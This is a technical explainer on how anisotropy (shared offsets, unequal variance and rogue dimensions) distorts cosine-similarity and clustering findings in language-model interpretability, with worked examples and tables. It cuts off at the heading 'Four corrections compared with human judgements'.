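# How anisotropy and layerwise intrinsic dimension affect geometric findings in interpretability

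## What it means to say that features cluster

Interpretability research tries to explain a neural network's behaviour from the numbers inside it. In language models, much of this work is geometric: researchers treat long lists of these numbers as vectors (arrows in a space of several thousand dimensions) and ask which ones point in similar directions. They often report that features or concepts "cluster", meaning that, for example, the vectors for *afraid* and *scared* nearly coincide, or those for several San Francisco landmarks lie close together. The standard measure of closeness is cosine similarity, which reflects more than similarity in meaning. How much we can conclude from a reported cluster therefore depends on which vectors the researchers compared and what they compared the result with.

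### Activations, concept vectors and sparse autoencoders

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector. A stack of layers then updates these vectors. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the transformer, the standard design for language models, in terms of a residual stream, which is each token's original vector plus the outputs that all the layers so far have added to it. An activation is the model's vector for one token at one layer, and it is often read from the residual stream. After the last layer, the model scores each possible next token by taking the dot product of the residual stream with that token's unembedding vector.

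A feature direction is a direction in this space that researchers take to represent one concept or property. They find these directions in two main ways.

The first method starts from labelled text and yields a concept vector. In *Cross-modal Steering Vectors Exist Across Both Image and Text Generation*, Zeng, Subramani and colleagues (2026) wrote 100 pairs of sentences like "a person is happy" and "a person is sad". They took the activation of the last token in each sentence, subtracted the "sad" activation from the "happy" one in each pair, and averaged the differences. The result equals the mean "happy" activation minus the mean "sad" one. If a concept has no natural opposite, researchers can subtract an overall average instead, as Hollowell (2026) did for 171 emotions in *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model*.

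A sparse autoencoder (SAE) needs no labels. It is a separate network that learns to rebuild a model's activations from a large dictionary of directions, with only a few in use at a time. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, trained SAEs with up to 34 million dictionary entries on Claude 3 Sonnet, a model from the company Anthropic; on average fewer than 300 entries were active on a given token. The reconstruction has the form

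$$\hat{x} = b + \sum_i f_i(x)\, d_i$$

where $f_i(x)$ is the strength of entry $i$ on activation $x$, $d_i$ is that entry's decoder direction, and $b$ is a constant vector that training also sets. When researchers speak of the geometry of SAE features, they usually mean the angles between the $d_i$.

### Cosine similarity

The cosine similarity of two vectors is their dot product divided by the product of their lengths:

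$$\cos(u,v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\|u\|\,\|v\|}$$

Cosine similarity is 1 when two vectors point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions. In a toy two-dimensional space, the activations $(4,3)$ and $(3,4)$ have a dot product of 24 and each has length 5, so their cosine is 24/25, or 0.96. If the mean of all activations at this layer is $(3,3)$, subtracting it leaves $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$, whose cosine is 0. Subtracting the mean moves the origin, which changes the angle between the two vectors but not the distance between the two points.

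Rotating a set of vectors leaves the cosines between them unchanged, but stretching their coordinates by different amounts can change them. Elhage and colleagues point out that one can rotate the whole residual stream, along with every matrix that reads from it or writes to it, without changing the model's behavior, so it helps that cosine does not depend on this arbitrary choice. *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?* (Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus, 2024) studies linear models of the kind that recommender systems use, which hold one vector per user and one per item. Under one common training objective, one can stretch the coordinates of the user vectors and shrink those of the item vectors to compensate without changing any prediction. In the full-rank case, one such rescaling makes the cosine between every two different items zero. The proof covers only linear models.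 Steck and colleagues expect similar trouble in deep networks but do not demonstrate it.

### How researchers claim a cluster

The simplest claim that features cluster is based on a high average cosine similarity over all pairs within a group, sometimes compared with the same average for other items. For instance, *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?* (2026) divides the average for one class of SAE features by the average for the rest and treats a ratio above 1 as tighter clustering. Such ratios are fragile because they change when both averages shift by the same amount. Averages of 0.10 and 0.02 give a ratio of 5, but adding 0.5 to both lowers the ratio to about 1.15, although the difference between the groups is the same.

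A nearest-neighbour list depends only on the order of the cosines, so it would not change if every cosine rose by the same amount. For example, Templeton and colleagues list the features whose decoder directions are closest to that of a "Golden Gate Bridge" feature, and find features for Alcatraz and the Presidio among them.

Clustering algorithms go further and divide the whole set. K-means starts with a chosen number of groups, $k$. It assigns each vector to the nearest of $k$ centres, moves each centre to the average of its members, and repeats. Because it uses straight-line distances, a shared offset has no effect unless the researcher first scales all vectors to unit length, in which case the offset matters, as it does for cosine. Spectral clustering builds a network of links between similar items and uses the eigenvectors of a matrix derived from that network to find groups with few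 links between them. A cruder version links every pair whose cosine is above a fixed threshold and calls each connected set a cluster. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) does this with a threshold of 0.5 for SAE directions from the model Mistral-7B. With a fixed threshold, the clusters depend on the overall level of the cosines.

K-means returns $k$ groups whether or not the data contain any. Pérez-Reche (2026) notes in *The elbow statistic* that even procedures meant to choose the number of groups tend to find more than one in unstructured data. Repeating the algorithm from different random starts gives some protection. Hollowell did this 50 times, sorting emotion vectors into ten groups, and found that the cores of the groups were stable but their borders shifted. The partitions agreed with one another at 0.686 on an index where 1 means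 identical and 0 means chance agreement.

t-SNE and UMAP plot high-dimensional points in two dimensions while trying to keep neighbours together, and the plots often show sharply separated clusters. In *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably*, Bergam, Snoeck and Verma (2025) proved that for any clustered dataset there is another whose clusters are weaker by any chosen factor but whose possible t-SNE plots are exactly the same. Their proof adds the same constant to all the squared distances between points, which cancels out of the t-SNE calculation. For vectors of unit length the squared distance is $2 - 2\cos$, so raising all the cosines by the same amount doesn't change the plot either. A t-SNE plot can therefore correctly show which points are near each other and still give no information about how strongly they cluster. The theorem does not cover UMAP, but Hollowell labels a UMAP plot of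 the emotion vectors "illustrative only", which seems sensible.

### What counts as chance

Whether a cosine of 0.3 is high depends on what one would expect without the claimed structure. The chance baseline is the distribution of the metric when that structure is absent. The textbook baseline uses random vectors that are equally likely to point in any direction. In $d$ dimensions, their cosines average 0 with a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{d}$, which is 0.016 for $d = 4096$, a typical width for a mid-sized model. Zeng and colleagues use this baseline and count a cosine as above chance when it exceeds two standard deviations. At this width the threshold is about 0.03, so even a cosine of 0.1 is well above chance.

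The baseline has to go through the same selection as the data. Among a million random directions in 4,096 dimensions, a direction's nearest neighbour has a cosine of about 0.08 with it, five times the standard deviation, only because it is the closest of a million. Subtracting the grand mean from $n$ vectors also changes their cosines. The resulting vectors sum to zero, so if they have equal lengths, their average pairwise cosine must be $-1/(n-1)$, which is −0.25 for five emotions and negligible for 171.

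Real activations favour some directions, and this can change the baseline substantially. If vectors effectively vary along only ten directions, the cosines of random pairs have a spread of about 0.3, and the number of directions in use changes from layer to layer. In *Calibrating Interpretability Instruments Before Trusting Their Verdicts*, Reblitz-Richardson (2026) drew random directions with the same variances and correlations as a model's activations. The 95th percentile of the absolute cosine was 0.26 for OLMo-3, 0.90 for Llama and 0.995 for Qwen, so a cosine of 0.8 would be unusual only in OLMo-3.

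The covariance-matched baseline is not necessarily the right one, since each baseline takes a different structure for granted. When a few huge coordinates dominate the covariance, the baseline can sit so close to its maximum that no finding could exceed it. Reblitz-Richardson treats this as a measurement failure, and rescales the coordinates before recomputing both the directions and the baseline. *SteerCheck* (2026) compares a concept vector with three kinds of random direction: unconstrained, confined to the eight directions of greatest variance, and built from the same paired differences with their signs flipped at random. The sign-flipped directions preserve nearly everything about how the researchers built the concept vector except its link to the labels, though they may still point partly along the original.

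### Four kinds of vector

Papers report cosines for vectors of quite different origin, often under the single name "representations".

*Single-token activations* contain whatever all activations at a layer have in common. In UniAR, a model that generates both text and images, Zeng and colleagues found an average cosine similarity of 0.75 between the activations of random text tokens at the middle layers. After they scaled the activations to unit length and subtracted a common centre, the average was 0.17.

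Averaging activations into *group means*, such as the mean over all "happy" sentences, removes much of the variation between individual tokens but keeps all of the shared offset. The raw cosines between group means therefore tend to be even higher. Centring is necessary, and the choice of centre affects the result. Zeng and colleagues subtracted the midpoint between the text mean and the image mean, which puts sentences and pictures on opposite sides of the origin. The mean for happy sentences and the mean for happy images then had a cosine of −0.34.

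A *difference of means* removes the offset, because the offset is present in both terms and cancels. The happy-minus-sad vectors from text and from images, computed from the same material at the same layers, had a cosine of +0.47. Whether "happy" counts as similar in text and images therefore depends on which vectors are compared. Differences can still share other components after the offset cancels. In *Decomposing and Steering Functional Metacognition in Large Language Models* (2026), mean-difference vectors for six supposedly distinct properties lay mostly along one direction, which carried at least 68 per cent of their variance in every model. The paper attributes this to a signal common to all six comparisons, namely that someone had modified the prompt.

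*Learned directions* are produced by training and include SAE decoder directions, unembedding vectors and the weights of probes, which are simple classifiers that predict a label from an activation. None of these is an average of activations, so none has to contain the offset; in an SAE, the constant $b$ can absorb it. Their angles reflect the training objective as well as the model. For the six properties above, the probe weights were nearly orthogonal in Qwen3-235B, with no absolute cosine above 0.15, and the paper interprets this as structure that the mean differences had hidden. However, probes could be nearly orthogonal even if the activations for their concepts differ in much the same way, because a probe can give weight to a coordinate just to cancel noise. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) compared probe weights with class-mean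 differences across 150 probes and found them far apart. The median cosine between the weights and a vector nearly identical to the mean difference was 0.30 in one model and 0.23 in another.

So a distortion of single-token cosines may not affect concept vectors, and a clean result for decoder directions does not prove a claim about activations.

### Three ways a cosine can mislead

All cosine similarities can rise or fall together without changing how pairs rank. Such a shift makes fixed thresholds unreliable, along with any argument that relies on a cosine being "high", but it does not change nearest-neighbour lists.

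One large coordinate can change the *ranking* of pairs by cosine similarity. Let $p = (1,0,10)$, $q = (0,1,10)$ and $r = (1,0,-10)$. On the first two coordinates, $p$ is identical to $r$ and orthogonal to $q$. With the third coordinate included, $\cos(p,q)$ is 0.99 and $\cos(p,r)$ is −0.98, so $q$ replaces $r$ as the nearest neighbour of $p$, and changing the similarity threshold cannot restore the original order.

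The *chance baseline* can be wrong even when the level and ranking are both sound. For example, a correctly measured cosine of 0.3 looks high against a baseline of 0.016, but it is no higher than chance if the correct baseline for the data is 0.3.

A shared offset shifts the level, and it also changes the ranking when vectors differ in length or in how far they point along the offset. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025) gives an example from a related problem, matching neurons to concepts by the cosine of their values across many inputs. Adding 1 to all the neurons' activations reduced the accuracy score of the cosine-based ranking to below 0.05, but it didn't change the results for Pearson correlation, which subtracts the mean first.

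Distortions can also make a finding look weaker. *Calibrating WEAT Against Anisotropy* (2026), on tests of association between word vectors, argues that unequal variance can compress a real signal as easily as inflate it, since directions with large variance may mask real differences along those with small variance. If a distortion created a cluster, correcting for it should leave the members no closer to one another than to outsiders. If it only exaggerated the cluster, the cosine similarities should fall but stay above a baseline that has gone through the same correction, and the same items should remain neighbours. The question is whether distortions account for the clusters that researchers have reported or only change their apparent strength.

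## Anisotropy as shared offset and unequal variance

A set of vectors is anisotropic if it favours some directions over others, and isotropic if it doesn't. Researchers use "anisotropy" for two different things. The vectors may share an offset, so that the whole cloud sits to one side of the origin, or they may vary far more along some directions than along others. An offset raises the typical cosine similarity between vectors, while unequal variance widens the range of cosines that unrelated vectors produce by chance.

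### Two measurements under one name

The older measurement is the average cosine similarity between the vectors of randomly chosen tokens, which would be 0 if the vectors were isotropic. Ethayarajh applied it to BERT, ELMo and GPT-2 in *How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?* (2019). In GPT-2, the average was roughly 0.6 in layers 2 to 8, then rose steeply to close to 1 in the last layer. Ethayarajh concluded that the vectors occupy a narrow cone.

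The other measurement is the share of variance in the top direction. To compute it, one subtracts the mean vector, finds the direction along which the vectors vary most, and divides the variance along that direction by the total variance. If the variance is split equally among $d$ directions, the share is $1/d$. A related score by Rudman and colleagues, *IsoScore* (2021), measures how evenly the variance is divided among all directions. They argue that average cosine does not adequately measure this evenness, and Rudman and Eickhoff add in *Stable Anisotropic Regularization* (2023) that many claims about isotropy in language models still rely on average cosine.

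Either measurement can be high while the other is low. If points have 1,000 independent coordinates, each with mean 0 and variance 1, adding the same vector of length 50 to all of them raises the average cosine to about 0.71, but each direction still accounts for only 0.1 per cent of the variance. If there is no offset and one coordinate has variance 999 instead, that coordinate accounts for half of the total variance, but the average cosine is 0 because pairs of points are as likely to have opposite signs on it as the same sign.

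Some models are anisotropic by both average cosine and IsoScore. In *A Look at the Isotropy of Pretrained Protein Language Models*, Hakim, Roy and Rahman (2025) applied both measures to models that read proteins as strings of amino acids. Two of these models, ProtBERT and ProtXLNet, effectively used only 2 to 14 dimensions.

### What a shared offset does to a cosine

Write the activations of two random tokens as $x = m + z$ and $y = m + w$. Here $m$ is the shared offset, and $z$ and $w$ are the parts specific to each token, which average to zero. Let $V$ be the total variance, meaning the sum of the variances of all coordinates. The dot product is

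$$x \cdot y = \|m\|^2 + m \cdot z + m \cdot w + z \cdot w$$

For unrelated tokens the last three terms average to zero, which leaves $\|m\|^2$. The squared length of each vector averages $\|m\|^2 + V$. If many directions share the variance, lengths differ little from one vector to the next, and the average cosine is approximately

$$\rho = \frac{\|m\|^2}{\|m\|^2 + V}$$

In the example with 1,000 coordinates, $\|m\|^2$ is 2,500 and $V$ is 1,000, so unrelated pairs have a cosine of 2,500/3,500, or about 0.71. If two related tokens have token-specific parts with a cosine of 0.30, their dot product is larger by 0.30 × 1,000, and their overall cosine is 2,800/3,500, or 0.80. Centring (subtracting the mean vector from every activation) restores the values 0 and 0.30.

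More generally, a pair with centred cosine $c$ has a raw cosine of about $\rho + (1-\rho)\,c$. The offset raises cosines and multiplies the differences between them by $1-\rho$. Here a gap of 0.30 becomes 0.09, and if $\rho$ were 0.99 it would become 0.003. Chance variation shrinks too. If the coordinates are normally distributed, the raw cosines of unrelated pairs in this example have a standard deviation of only about 0.012. A raw cosine of 0.80 is therefore good evidence of a relation when compared with the 0.71 expected for unrelated pairs, rather than with 0.

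The formula is linear and increasing, so the offset preserves the ranking of pairs as long as the token-specific parts have equal lengths and are perpendicular to the offset. Unequal lengths can reverse the ranking. Suppose a third token has a token-specific part half as long as the others, perpendicular to both the offset and the first token's token-specific part. Its raw cosine with the first token is $2{,}500/\sqrt{3{,}500 \times 2{,}750}$, or 0.81. This unrelated token ranks above the related one, at 0.80, because its shorter token-specific part leaves it closer in direction to the shared offset.

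*Revisiting Anisotropy in Language Transformers* (Bernas, Jourdan and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier findings that frequent tokens have shorter input embeddings than rare ones. If the same holds for centred activations deeper in the network, frequent words will appear in the raw nearest-neighbour lists of many words they have little in common with.

A difference of means cancels the offset only if both groups of text have the same offset. If the groups differ in format or position as well as in the concept, the difference between their offsets remains in the concept vector.

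### Offsets measured in GPT-2 and Gemma-2

In *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation*, Adler, Byers and Crovella (2026) measured the offset at every layer of two models. For each of the 1,000 most frequent tokens in a model's vocabulary, they averaged the token's activations over all its occurrences in a sample of web text. They then recorded the mean of these 1,000 averages and how far the averages lay from it. If $r$ is the typical distance from the mean divided by the mean's length, the offset formula gives an expected cosine of $1/(1+r^2)$.

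| Model | Layer | Length of offset | Mean distance from it | Ratio $r$ | Expected cosine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0 | 2.4 | 2.7 | 1.12 | 0.44 |
| GPT-2 | 1 | 34.8 | 26.6 | 0.76 | 0.63 |
| GPT-2 | 8 | 67.0 | 53.7 | 0.80 | 0.61 |
| GPT-2 | 11 | 166.3 | 78.6 | 0.47 | 0.82 |
| GPT-2 | 12 | 379.1 | 114.8 | 0.30 | 0.92 |
| Gemma-2 | 0 | 25.5 | 78.3 | 3.07 | 0.10 |
| Gemma-2 | 2 | 50.6 | 61.8 | 1.22 | 0.40 |
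| Gemma-2 | 8 | 64.7 | 56.8 | 0.88 | 0.56 |
| Gemma-2 | 14 | 114.5 | 72.3 | 0.63 | 0.72 |
| Gemma-2 | 20 | 185.3 | 139.0 | 0.75 | 0.64 |
| Gemma-2 | 26 | 424.3 | 280.6 | 0.66 | 0.70 |

The conversion gives 0.60 to 0.62 for layers 2 to 8 of GPT-2, which agrees with the average of roughly 0.6 that Ethayarajh found by comparing words directly. The agreement is looser in the last layer. Some discrepancy is expected, because averaging over occurrences removes the variation between uses of the same word. That variation is large in late layers. When Adler and colleagues gave every coordinate equal weight, token identity explained 90 per cent of the variance at GPT-2's input but only about 25 per cent by layer 11. Single tokens are therefore more scattered than the averages in the table, which by itself would lower their cosines.

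The Gemma-2 rows show why a fixed cosine threshold doesn't work for a whole network. A cosine of 0.5 is far above the expected value at layer 0 and well below it at layer 14. The length of the offset is also not informative by itself. It nearly quadruples between layers 14 and 26, but the scatter grows too, so the expected cosine hardly changes. Adler and colleagues centre the vectors before computing any of their accuracy measures because the offset would otherwise dominate every similarity.

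The position of the centre depends on how the mean is weighted. Adler and colleagues give each of the 1,000 vocabulary entries equal weight, whereas an average over running text would give much more weight to "the" and to commas.

### What unequal variance does to the chance baseline

Centring brings the average cosine of unrelated pairs to about 0 but does not determine how widely their cosines scatter. Let $\lambda_1, \lambda_2, \dots$ be the variances along the principal directions. For two independent centred vectors, the squared dot product averages $\sum_i \lambda_i^2$, and the squared length of each averages $\sum_i \lambda_i$. The average squared cosine is therefore approximately

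$$\frac{\sum_i \lambda_i^2}{\left(\sum_i \lambda_i\right)^2} = \frac{1}{\mathrm{PR}}$$

where PR is the participation ratio, a count of the directions in effective use. The standard deviation of chance cosines is about $1/\sqrt{\mathrm{PR}}$. It equals the textbook value $1/\sqrt{d}$ only if all $d$ directions have the same variance.

The approximation weakens when very few directions dominate, because the vectors' lengths then vary a lot. In the earlier example, where one coordinate holds half the variance, the participation ratio is 4 and the formula gives a spread of 0.5. With normally distributed values, the true spread is about 0.34, which is still more than ten times the 0.032 expected from the 1,000 coordinates.

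In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) studied the vectors that individual layers of Llama 3.1 8B add to the residual stream. They found that adjacent layers often partly undo each other, with an average cosine of around −0.2 between their contributions on the same token. As a chance baseline, they paired one layer's contribution on one token with the next layer's contribution on a different token. These mismatched pairs had a mean cosine of −0.004 and a standard deviation of 0.033, about twice the 0.016 expected for random directions in the model's 4,096-dimensional activation space.

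The measured spread corresponds to about 940 effective directions. This fits reasonably well with the paper's finding that 500 to 800 principal components hold 80 per cent of the variance in a layer's contributions. If variance were divided equally among those components, and equally among the rest, the participation ratio would be between about 770 and 1,230, and the predicted spread between 0.029 and 0.036. Real variances are less even, which should make the spread larger. However, each pair here comes from two layers with different covariances, and chance cosines between layers are smaller when their dominant directions are not aligned. The experiment therefore confirms that width gives too narrow a baseline, but it does not test the formula exactly.

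Patrawala and colleagues count a cosine below −0.1 as one layer correcting another. That threshold is six standard deviations from the mean under the width-based baseline, but only three under the empirical one. Under the empirical baseline, about one unrelated pair in 600 would fall below the threshold if the cosines were normally distributed. The main finding still holds, because a typical value of −0.2 is six standard deviations from the empirical mean.

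Full activations can be much more concentrated than the contributions of single layers. The covariance-matched threshold of 0.26 that Reblitz-Richardson found for OLMo-3 corresponds to about 57 effective directions. The thresholds of 0.90 for Llama and 0.995 for Qwen imply that one or a few directions hold nearly all the variance.

### Where anisotropy comes from

An early explanation of anisotropy starts from the training objective. Suppose a model's final activation is $h$ and it gives probability $p_k$ to token $k$, whose unembedding vector is $w_k$. If some other token is correct, training moves $w_k$ by a small multiple of $-p_k h$, away from the current activation. A rare token is almost never correct, so nearly all of its updates push its vector away from the average activation. Godey, de la Clergerie and Sagot (2024), in *Anisotropy Is Inherent to Self-Attention in Transformers*,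 summarise two papers along these lines. Gao and colleagues (2019) traced the degeneration of representations to rare and unused tokens. Biś and colleagues (2021) described the result as a common drift and found that subtracting the mean left the vectors almost perfectly isotropic.

Godey and colleagues doubted that rare tokens were the whole cause, so they measured average cosines in models for which that explanation should not hold. The language models they tested read characters or bytes, and so have few or no rare tokens. All of them had substantial anisotropy in at least one layer, and those that also predicted characters or bytes seemed to have more. In three speech models, wav2vec 2.0, HuBERT and Whisper, every layer had an average cosine of at least 0.2. The results for image models were mixed. Some vision transformers were close to isotropic, as were most of the convolutional networks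 they tested, which do not use self-attention.

Their alternative explanation is that self-attention, the operation that passes information between tokens, works better with an offset. Attention scores are dot products between "query" and "key" vectors, and focusing sharply on a few tokens requires scores of large magnitude. In training checkpoints of a BERT model, the average query and the average key drifted along a common line, in the same direction in early layers and in opposite directions in late ones, while attention became sharper. They also added an artificial offset to the inputs of an untrained transformer layer, and the outputs had a slightly higher average cosine than the inputs at every offset size. This makes the mechanism plausible, but the training evidence is a correlation within one family of text models.

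Godey and colleagues also report that in several models, including GPT-2, average cosine does not correlate with the length of the mean vector, and they take this as a sign that drift cannot fully explain anisotropy. The offset formula weakens that inference because average cosine depends on the size of the offset relative to the scatter. In GPT-2, the offset nearly doubles between layers 1 and 8 while the expected cosine stays near 0.6. The offset could therefore account for all of the average cosine even when its length alone does not correlate with it.

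Machina and Mercer (2024), in *Anisotropy is Not Inherent to Transformers*, found that the larger Pythia models have isotropic embedding spaces, even though these models are transformers trained on ordinary next-token prediction. Machina and Mercer attribute this to the final layer normalisation, which the models optimise for isotropy during training. This step rescales the activation just before the model makes its prediction. Layer normalisation usually includes a learned constant vector, which can cancel an offset. The final space could therefore be isotropic while the layers before it are not, in which case the two papers disagree less than their titles suggest. Still, "inherent" is too strong if ordinary training can produce an exception.

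Anisotropy can also arise without self-attention. In *Lost in State Space*, Wagh and Singh (2026) studied Mamba-130M, a language model that replaces attention with a running state updated at each token. The raw states for different sentences had an average cosine of 0.9999. Wagh and Singh suggest that the update pushes every state in roughly the same direction, so that a common component builds up over the length of a text. For vectors made by averaging the model's outputs over a sentence, they report 0.9966 on a standard set of sentence pairs and 0.453 on ten unrelated sentences, two figures that are hard to reconcile.

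These accounts mainly concern the offset, while Bernas and colleagues offer one that bears more on unequal variance. They suppose that activations lie near a curved surface of low dimension, and argue that training mostly strengthens directions along this surface. To test this, they estimated those directions from activations at various stages of training and compared them with the gradients used to update the model. The estimated directions carried a larger share of the gradient than an equal number of directions pointing off the surface. If they are right, variance becomes concentrated because training keeps reinforcing directions already in use.

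The offset and the concentration of variance may well have different causes, and each probably has several. Their causes matter less for interpreting a cosine than their sizes, which one can measure directly at the layer in question.

### Whether anisotropy harms clustering

Researchers disagree about whether anisotropy is harmful partly because they mean different things by harm. *Shrink the longest* (2025) treats anisotropy as a defect and cites benefits of isotropy for tasks that compare meanings and for how fast models learn. In *Stable Anisotropic Regularization*, however, Rudman and Eickhoff adjusted isotropy during training and found that making the vectors *less* isotropic improved performance on most of the tasks and models they tried. These results concern model performance, and a model can perform well even if the raw cosines between its activations are misleading.

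Wagh and Singh's experiment shows how easily the two questions are confused. An offset makes the differences between states small relative to the length of the vectors, but it does not remove them. Wagh and Singh trained a small classifier on the raw Mamba states to judge whether sentences were grammatical, and they conclude that the states are effectively constant because it gave the same answer for all 1,043 test sentences. But a classifier trained on the same kind of state distinguished positive from negative reviews with 79 per cent accuracy, so the states must differ in ways that carry meaning.

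In *Is Anisotropy Truly Harmful?*, Ait-Saada and Nadif (2023) changed the isotropy of sentence vectors, clustered them, and found that anisotropy had only a limited effect on cluster quality. A limited effect is expected for the offset, at least with k-means on unscaled vectors.

Unequal variance is a harder case because real clusters produce it. Suppose activations form ten tight groups of equal size, with the group centres equally far apart. After centring, all of the variance lies in nine directions, however wide the model is, and the participation ratio is 9. The covariance-matched chance spread is then $1/\sqrt{9}$, or 0.33. Because the clusters themselves widen this baseline, two members of the same group, with a cosine of 1, are only three standard deviations above chance. Conversely, a space with equal variance in all directions cannot contain a few tight, well-separated groups. Bernas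 and colleagues cite a similar result, that full isotropy is not always compatible with clustered representations.

According to *Anisotropy Decides Cosine vs. Rank Metrics for Text Embeddings* (Parupudi, 2026), Cai and colleagues (2021) found that a language model's representation space breaks into clusters and curved surfaces that are locally more isotropic than the space as a whole. *Meaning at the Planck scale?* (2024) suggests that this local isotropy may explain why BERT performs well despite its global anisotropy, and notes that attempts to reduce anisotropy have had mixed results. Local isotropy does not show whether the clusters are meaningful, because measuring it requires centring each cluster on its own mean, which removes the differences between clusters. Those differences could reflect topic, but they could equally reflect word frequency or punctuation.

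The clearest evidence of harm concerns cosine similarity. Parupudi compared 19 similarity measures on 19 text encoders, scoring each measure by how well its ranking of sentence pairs matched human labels. The best alternative improved on cosine by an average of only 0.001 in rank correlation on the ten encoders with well-spread variance, but by 0.055 on the nine with concentrated variance. The larger improvement persisted when Parupudi scaled all vectors to the same length, so differences in length did not cause it. Deleting the directions with the most variance restored most of cosine's accuracy on the concentrated encoders and changed little on the others, although it also removes any meaning those directions carry.

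Parupudi found that correlation and cosine rank pairs of vectors almost identically. Correlation subtracts from each vector the average of its own coordinates, a single number, so it leaves most of the shared offset in place and gives little of the benefit of centring. The alternative to cosine that worked best on the concentrated encoders replaces each coordinate's value with its rank within the vector, which limits how much one very large coordinate can contribute. The share of variance held by the single most variable coordinate predicted how much the alternatives would help, with a rank correlation of 0.86 across the 19 encoders.

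## Rogue dimensions and the effect of standardising them

In many language models, one to three of an activation's hundreds or thousands of coordinates supply most of the cosine similarity between activations. Timkey and van Schijndel (2021), in *All Bark and No Bite*, called these coordinates rogue dimensions. A rogue dimension has a mean or variance large enough to dominate cosine similarity. The study covers four older models (GPT-2, BERT, RoBERTa and XLNet), but it remains the most complete account of the problem and of the simple ways to correct it.

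### Splitting a cosine by coordinate

A dot product is a sum over coordinates, so a cosine is one too:

$$\cos(u,v) = \sum_i \frac{u_i v_i}{\|u\|\,\|v\|}$$

The cosine similarity of two vectors is a sum of terms, one for each coordinate. Timkey and van Schijndel averaged each term over random pairs of tokens, then divided it by the average cosine to get that coordinate's share. All four models have 768 coordinates, so if every coordinate contributed equally, each share would be 0.13 per cent.

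The sample was 500,000 random pairs drawn from 85,000 tokens of random Wikipedia articles, in passages of 128 tokens. In layer 11 of XLNet, the average cosine was 0.98, and one coordinate contributed 99.6 per cent of it. One coordinate contributed 88 per cent in layer 11 of BERT and 76 per cent in the last layer of GPT-2. In layer 11 of GPT-2, three coordinates contributed about 27 per cent each. The pattern was absent in layer 2 of XLNet, where the average cosine was only 0.05 and the top coordinate contributed 4 per cent of it. Word2Vec and GloVe, two older systems that give each word a single fixed vector, had no dominant coordinate in the same test.

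A coordinate's average contribution depends mainly on the square of its mean, so these shares show which coordinates make up most of the shared offset. In the last layer of XLNet, coordinate 667 had a mean of 180, while the other coordinates had a mean of −0.08 and a standard deviation of 0.77, so the offset there points almost exactly along one axis. When Timkey and van Schijndel removed the five coordinates with the largest contributions, the average cosine fell to 0.25 or less in every layer of every model. They conclude that anisotropy, as measured by average cosine, comes from a few coordinates and is not a property of the whole space.

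Rogue dimensions also appear in at least one kind of speech model. *Assessing the Impact of Anisotropy in Neural Representations of Speech* (2025) reports that, in every layer after the input, the highest coordinate mean is several orders of magnitude larger than the second highest. Means of this size explain a high average cosine similarity, but they do not by themselves show that cosine similarity ranks pairs of representations wrongly.

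### Why a large mean and a large variance do different harm

A coordinate with the same large value for every token raises all cosines but mostly keeps their order. A coordinate with large variance disrupts that order more. Suppose a coordinate equals 10 for half the tokens and −10 for the other half, while the remaining coordinates form a vector of length 3. Two tokens with the same sign have a cosine of at least 0.83, and two with opposite signs have a cosine of at most −0.83. Every same-sign pair therefore ranks above every opposite-sign pair, whatever the other coordinates contain. The average cosine is close to 0, so the space looks isotropic by that measure despite this distortion.

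A coordinate can have both a large mean and a large variance. If XLNet's coordinate 667 were 180 for every token, the means and standard deviations above would imply an average cosine of about 0.99 in the last layer. The measured average was 0.88, so the coordinate must vary a good deal from token to token.

Timkey and van Schijndel tested whether rogue dimensions change rankings by removing the one, three or five coordinates with the largest contributions and recomputing the cosine of every pair. They calculated $r^2$, the share of the variation in the original cosines that the new ones account for. If the removed coordinates had only raised all cosines by a constant, or shrunk the differences between them by the same factor, $r^2$ would be 1.

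| Model and layer | Average cosine | Share from top coordinate | Share from top three | $r^2$ with one removed | $r^2$ with three removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 6 | 0.485 | 35% | 74% | 0.853 | 0.684 |
| GPT-2, 11 | 0.640 | 28% | 81% | 0.967 | 0.352 |
| GPT-2, 12 | 0.885 | 76% | 97% | 0.819 | 0.232 |
| BERT, 6 | 0.382 | 79% | 80% | 0.343 | 0.338 |
| BERT, 11 | 0.506 | 88% | 89% | 0.046 | 0.048 |
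| RoBERTa, 12 | 0.745 | 66% | 95% | 0.566 | 0.301 |
| XLNet, 2 | 0.050 | 4% | 9% | 1.000 | 0.987 |
| XLNet, 12 | 0.884 | 97% | 98% | 0.028 | 0.024 |

In layer 11 of BERT and layer 12 of XLNet, removing the dominant coordinate of the 768 leaves cosines that are almost unrelated to the original ones. A nearest-neighbour list from either layer would mostly reflect a single number per token. A coordinate can also contribute most of the average cosine while having much less effect on rankings. In the last layer of GPT-2, the top coordinate supplies 76 per cent of the average cosine, but the cosines computed without it still have an $r^2$ of 0.819 with the original ones. Rankings there change much more when the next two coordinates are also removed.

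The published values for removing three and five coordinates are identical to three decimal places in every layer of all four transformers, but they differ for Word2Vec and GloVe. This looks like a copying error, so the last column may describe the removal of five coordinates. A few extreme pairs can also largely determine $r^2$. Timkey and van Schijndel found that the coordinate with the highest variance often separates full stops, or the first token of a passage, from everything else. They report no version of the test without those tokens, so ordinary words might keep more of their ranking than the table suggests.

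Euclidean distance has the same problem. When Timkey and van Schijndel repeated the test with it, removing the coordinates with the most variance, $r^2$ fell to 0.007 in layer 8 of GPT-2 and 0.002 in layer 9, compared with 0.797 and 0.490 for cosine. K-means on unscaled vectors is unaffected by a shared offset, but a coordinate with very large variance can determine the clusters almost alone.

### Four corrections compared with human judgements

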